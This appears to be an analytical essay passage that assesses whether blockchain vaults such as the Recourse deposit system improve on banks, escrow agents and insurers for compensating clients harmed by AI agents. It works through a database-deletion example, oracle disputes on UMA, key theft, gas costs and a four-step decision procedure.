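A client can build all five mechanisms from contracts, ordinary signatures, a bank account and an insurance policy. Many designers still use a blockchain, mainly because they don't want to rely on the provider or a marketplace to release the money. Recourse, the deposit system of Bindschaedler and colleagues, is a useful test of this choice because it compares a blockchain vault with an ordinary escrow that follows the same payout rule.

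### How Recourse settles a failed action

Recourse doesn't cover irreversible payments, as mentioned earlier. Suppose instead that the client lets the supplier agent delete duplicate invoices from an accounting database. The provider first registers a contract with eight parts. The cap and deposit below match the paper's database example, and the other details are invented:

| Part of the contract | Supplier agent |
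|---|---|
| Action | Delete duplicate invoices |
| Scope | The invoice table only |
| Repair | Restore last night's backup |
| Covered loss | Lost invoices and downtime |
| Payout rule | $1 per lost invoice and $5 per minute of downtime, up to $1,000 |
| Deposit | $10,000 |
| Evidence | A receipt signed by the company that hosts the database |
| Deadlines | One day for the repair, seven days for a claim, two days for a challenge |

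The agent may act only if the repair is available, the contract covers every side effect of the action, and the deposit is large enough for all open claims. Suppose the agent deletes 2,000 invoices that weren't duplicates. The repair program restores 1,900 of them in 40 minutes, and the deposit then pays $100 for the invoices still missing and $200 for the downtime. Repairing first keeps the payout small and lets the parties measure the remaining loss. If the deposit paid out first, somebody would have to estimate the damage.

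The quality of the evidence determines how the claim proceeds:

| Grade | Who vouches for the receipt | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone can check it against public data | Automatic settlement |
| 1 | The outside service, such as the database host | Automatic settlement |
| 2 | The provider's own software | Arbitration |
| 3 | Only the person making the claim | The contract's default rule |

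To get an automatic settlement, the client files a claim and posts a bond. Anyone can dispute the claim during the challenge period by posting another bond. If nobody does, the vault pays, even if nobody has looked at the receipts. An arbitrator decides claims with missing evidence or a failed repair, but can't award more than the cap. The client gets no payout for harm outside the contract, such as a leak of the invoices.

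Bindschaedler and colleagues also ran the software on a local database, a code repository and a simulated cloud service. All the receipts in these tests were grade 2, so none would have qualified for automatic settlement. They leave obtaining signed receipts from real hosting companies to future work.

### Why the losses were identical

In the synthetic database test described at the start, the deposit and the ordinary escrow each cut uncompensated harm by about half. The reductions were identical because both systems used the same payout rule and faced the same faults. The test can't show which custodian is safer, because the simulated escrow holder never refused to pay and the simulated vault never lost money through a programming error.

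The detailed results also suggest that payouts explain only part of the reduction in uncompensated harm. In one setting, permissions and local repair left 5,000 units of harm uncompensated, while each deposit system left 2,470. Payouts account for 1,198 of the 2,530-unit difference. The other 1,332 units were saved because the deposit systems let fewer harmful actions go ahead, and a client can refuse risky actions without a deposit or a blockchain.

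### False claims and simultaneous failures

Automatic settlement depends on somebody challenging false claims. When the simulation included inflated claims and nobody challenged them, losses rose about fivefold, from 3,782 to 18,853 units. Colluding challengers caused valid claims to be rejected, with a false rejection rate of 58%.

A stranger will challenge a claim only if the expected reward covers the work of inspecting it. Let *b* be the claimant's bond, *γb* the challenger's bond and *c* the cost of the inspection. Challenging pays if the probability that the claim is false exceeds

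(*γ* + *c*/*b*) / (1 + *γ*)

If each side posts a $50 bond and an inspection costs $20, a stranger must be more than 70% sure that a claim is false before challenging it is profitable. If the inspection costs $50, a challenge is never profitable. The provider has more reason to inspect because a successful challenge also saves its deposit. For a false claim of $300, the provider only has to be more than 17.5% sure.

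A deposit of half the payout cap left 6,260 units uncompensated, and one equal to the cap left 4,760. Raising the deposit further made no difference when failures were independent, because the cap already limited each payout, but simultaneous failures required a larger deposit. A deposit of ten times the cap covered bursts of eight failures but fell 2,983 units short in bursts of sixteen. The same limits would apply to a cash deposit held in a bank.

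### The claimed advantages of a blockchain

Bindschaedler and colleagues claim that a blockchain offers neutral custody, public challenge, payout without the provider's consent, and a portable history. They make these advantages look larger than they are by comparing the blockchain with an ordinary escrow in which the provider holds the money. A sensible client would instead choose a bank or licensed escrow agent that must pay when an arbitrator tells it to.

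Such a custodian is already neutral between the two sides, and it could lose its licence if it kept the money. It can still fail or be broken into. *When Can a Distributed Ledger Replace a Trusted Third Party?* (2018) warns that an attacker who takes over a trusted third party could delete or change its records. A blockchain makes such changes much harder, but the deposit may still depend on a company. Recourse holds deposits in USDC, a digital currency that Circle issues and redeems for dollars. Circle can freeze USDC at a particular address. In March 2023, USDC briefly fell below 90 cents because Circle kept part of its reserves at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just collapsed.

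Letting anyone challenge a claim is useful when outsiders can see the evidence, such as whether a payment took place on a public blockchain. But the supplier agent's log contains prices and bank details that the client wouldn't want to publish, and outsiders can't judge the claim without them. The provider knows the facts and has its own money at stake, so it will usually be the one to object, and it can also do that before an arbitrator.

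A custodian can also pay without the provider's consent if its contract requires it to follow the arbitrator's decision. If the custodian refuses, the client can sue it. Suing takes time and may not work in a country with unreliable courts, so a smart contract has an advantage there. But a smart contract can pay out only what it holds. If the deposit is $1,072 and the client loses $5,000, only a court can make an unwilling provider pay the rest from its other assets.

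Arbitrators' decisions are often confidential, and a marketplace's records may disappear when it closes, so a permanent public history would help future clients. But a provider can escape a bad history by starting again under a new identity, and an open registry like ERC-8004's does little to prevent this. An insurer or trade association could instead publish a signed list of claims against verified companies. The list would depend on whoever keeps it, but dishonest providers would find it harder to escape.

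### Getting outside facts onto a blockchain

A smart contract relies on a service called an oracle for information about outside events, such as a bank transfer or a phone call to a supplier. If the oracle reports something false, the contract will act on it, however secure the blockchain is.

An oracle can easily supply some facts, such as the value of a currency, by combining several published prices. But disputes about an agent's work usually require somebody to read records and interpret a promise. Recourse can send these disputes to Kleros, an online arbitration service that draws jurors from people who have staked its digital tokens. Recourse's public test used a stand-in because Kleros wasn't available on the test network.

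For automatic settlement, Recourse uses UMA, an oracle that accepts a claim unless somebody disputes it. UMA token holders normally vote on disputed claims, and those with more tokens have more votes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives a challenge period of two hours to two days and a voting time of 48 to 96 hours.

Most of the evidence on how well UMA works comes from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed outcomes up to November 2025, or about 1%. On Polymarket, a first dispute usually just restarts the process. After a second dispute, settlement took a median of 2.8 to 3.7 days, depending on the version of the system, much less than the two weeks the supplier agent's timetable allows for arbitration.

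It is harder to tell how often the outcomes are right. In the newest version Nechepurenko examined, more than 99.7% of first proposals matched the final outcome in each month from September to November 2025. But an unchallenged proposal automatically becomes the final outcome, so this figure would be high even if nobody noticed the errors.

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prediction market, with about $7 million in trading volume, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025. Someone proposed "yes" as the outcome although there was no qualifying agreement, and someone else challenged it. The voting process accepted "yes" anyway. The vote was final, so public evidence to the contrary couldn't change the result.

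A few large holders can dominate such votes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and the top thirteen controlled more than 65%, enough to decide the result. Voters may also have bet on the outcome. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reports a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that at least one voter had a financial stake in the result in more than 300 of the past year's disputes, nearly one in five. UMA penalises people who vote with the minority, so even an honest voter has a reason to guess how others will vote.

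A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA told the Journal that it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation. Many disputes are harmless. Of the 3,323 challenged cases that Liu and colleagues examined, 54% ended with a ruling that the proposal had come too early. The Ukrainian case is still a warning for anyone who wants token holders to rule on an agent's mistakes. Voters could at least read about Ukraine in the news, but a client would have to show them private records to prove that its provider had skipped a phone call.

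To protect against bad votes, Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone post a bond to have a trusted reviewer check the result. Voters who supported a false outcome would lose their stake, which would be used to compensate those harmed. This would make manipulation riskier, but the reviewer would be acting as an arbitrator. As the proof on fair exchange suggested, a blockchain doesn't remove the need for someone both sides trust.

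### Stolen keys, faulty code and irreversible payments

Whoever steals a private key can spend everything the key controls. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) considers simple keys held by the user the least suitable choice for agents, because usually nothing limits the damage from a theft. A safer wallet has built-in spending limits or requires two of three people to sign a large payment. A bank password can also be stolen, but the bank can freeze the account and replace the password.

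Mistakes in a smart contract can be just as costly. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites research that found vulnerabilities in an average of 10.2% of wallet contracts. In November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed code that hundreds of wallets from the company Parity depended on, making more than 500,000 ether inaccessible. A contract can't be repaired if nobody can change it, but letting an administrator change it means the client again has to trust the administrator. A small client probably can't assess the code itself, so it should at least ask for an independent review and put only a limited sum at risk.

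A smart contract that works as written can still pay the wrong party if it receives a false report. No bank can recall the money, though a stablecoin issuer such as Circle may be able to freeze it before the recipient moves it. A court can order the recipient to return it, but the client first has to find out who the recipient is. A waiting period before the payout gives both sides time to notice a mistake, but somebody also needs the power to stop the payment, and both sides have to trust that person.

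### What a claim costs

Blockchains such as Ethereum measure computing work in units called gas. Users pay for gas in gwei, each worth a billionth of an ether. An undisputed Recourse claim needs about 1.85 million units of gas, and a disputed one about 2.06 million. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the cost of an undisputed claim on Base at $278, but this assumes a price of 50 gwei. They measured only 0.011 gwei on Base's test network. At that price, they say, a claim costs less than a cent, but their own figures give about six cents:

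1,854,097 × 0.000000000011 × $3,000 ≈ $0.06

The first number is the gas, the second is the gas price in ether, and $3,000 is the assumed price of one ether. The same calculation gives very different results at other gas prices:

| Network and gas price | Undisputed claim | Disputed claim |
|---|---|---|
| Base, minimum price of 0.005 gwei | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Base test network, measured 0.011 gwei | $0.06 | $0.07 |
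| Ethereum, assumed 30 gwei | $167 | $185 |
| Base, assumed 50 gwei | $278 | $309 |

Base raised its minimum gas price to 0.005 gwei on 19 February 2026. The $278 is therefore based on a gas price 10,000 times the minimum. Prices rise when the network is busy, but a few cents is a much better estimate for an ordinary day. The totals include the cost of registering the contract, which the provider does only once. They leave out the bonds, the cost of the arbitrator and the fee for storing data on Ethereum.

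Gas fees this low are no reason to avoid a blockchain. Recording the agent's actions for verifiable insurance was similarly cheap, at less than a cent per session. An arbitrator's fee will usually be far higher, and the parties have to pay it whether or not they keep the deposit on a blockchain.

Moving the money can also cost more than the claim. A provider with dollars in the bank has to open an account with a company that sells digital currency, pass its identity checks, buy the currency and send it to the vault. If buying or selling costs 0.5%, converting a $1,072 deposit costs about $5 each way. Staff also have to guard the keys and account for the currency, which may earn no interest in the vault. A company that already earns and spends digital currency avoids most of this, but the supplier agent's money starts and ends in ordinary banks.

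### Where a blockchain helps

Xu makes a stronger case for a blockchain when agents trade with each other. One agent could hire another to run a calculation and lock the fee in a smart contract. The second agent would submit a mathematical proof that it had done the work, and the contract would check the proof and release the fee. This avoids the oracle problem because nobody has to report an outside fact to the contract. This arrangement works only if such a proof is practical, which rules out jobs such as choosing a good supplier.

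Very small payments are another possible use for a blockchain. Xu notes that card processors charge a minimum of about $0.30, far too much for an agent paying $0.001 for one answer from a model. Blockchain fees can also be too high. Base gives a fee of about $0.002 for a transaction that uses 200,000 units of gas at the minimum price, with ether at $2,000. A simple transfer needs less gas, but the agent would still have to combine many payments into one. A client can combine payments without a blockchain by paying a regular seller $20 in advance and letting it deduct each purchase. Prepaying becomes impractical if the agent buys once from each of a thousand sellers.

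Blockchain wallets also let agents start trading without opening a bank account. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects much of the early experimentation to take place on blockchains for this reason, but does not claim that they are safer. Skipping a bank's identity checks can leave a harmed client with nobody to sue. A client that wants both identity checks and automated payments can use an ordinary card system. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, describes Mastercard Agent Pay, which lets agents pay with card credentials within limits the customer has set. The survey also lists delays, fees and privacy among the practical problems of blockchain payments. Privacy would matter to the supplier agent's client, because payments on a public blockchain could show competitors which suppliers the client uses and how much it pays them.

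### The five mechanisms with and without a blockchain

| Mechanism | Version without a blockchain | What a blockchain would add | When that is worth having |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Login tokens or a signed statement from a company register | A registry that anyone can join and no single firm controls | The agents' owners share no login service or issuer they trust |
| Scoped permissions | Limits at the bank or in the client's gateway | Limits built into the wallet that holds the money | The agent spends digital currency |
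| Escrow | A licensed escrow agent or a marketplace | Release by fixed rules without a custodian | A program can check the work, or no custodian will serve both sides |
| Staking | Cash at a bank, a bank guarantee or a surety bond | A deposit that anyone can see and that pays without a custodian's help | Many strangers rely on the deposit, or courts can't reach the provider |
| Insurance | A policy from a regulated insurer | Visible reserves and automatic payouts | The insured event happens on the blockchain itself |

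A client can choose differently for each row. For example, it could use ordinary credentials and a bank deposit while the provider puts a hash of each day's log on a blockchain. Dated receipts from an independent company would do almost the same job as the blockchain.

### A short decision procedure

The computer scientists Karl Wüst and Arthur Gervais proposed a test that also works for agents. As *A Primer for Blockchain* (2019) summarises it, a blockchain makes sense only when several parties who don't trust each other want to change shared records and can't agree on a trusted third party that is available online. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends ordinary access controls, signed logs and central systems in other cases. A client and a provider can apply the test in four steps:

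1. **Do you know each other?** If each side can verify the other's legal identity, sign a contract and continue. If not, find out who the other side is or risk only what you can afford to lose, then go to step 4.
2. **Do you share a legal system?** Courts in different countries will also do if they enforce the same arbitrator's decisions. If a judgment would be worthless where the provider keeps its money, rely on a deposit held somewhere else.
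3. **Do you both trust a custodian?** If a bank, escrow agent or marketplace will hold the money at a reasonable price, use it. You don't need a blockchain.
4. **Can a program decide whether someone broke the promise?** If it can do so from data on the blockchain or from receipts signed by an independent party, a smart contract is a reasonable choice. Otherwise, agree on an arbitrator first, then ask whether that person or firm can also arrange for somebody to hold the money.

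The client and provider of the supplier agent can stop at step 3 and keep the deposit in a bank. An agent would reach step 4 if it were paying an unknown foreign seller in digital currency for a calculation with a checkable proof. In that case, a smart contract may well be the best option.
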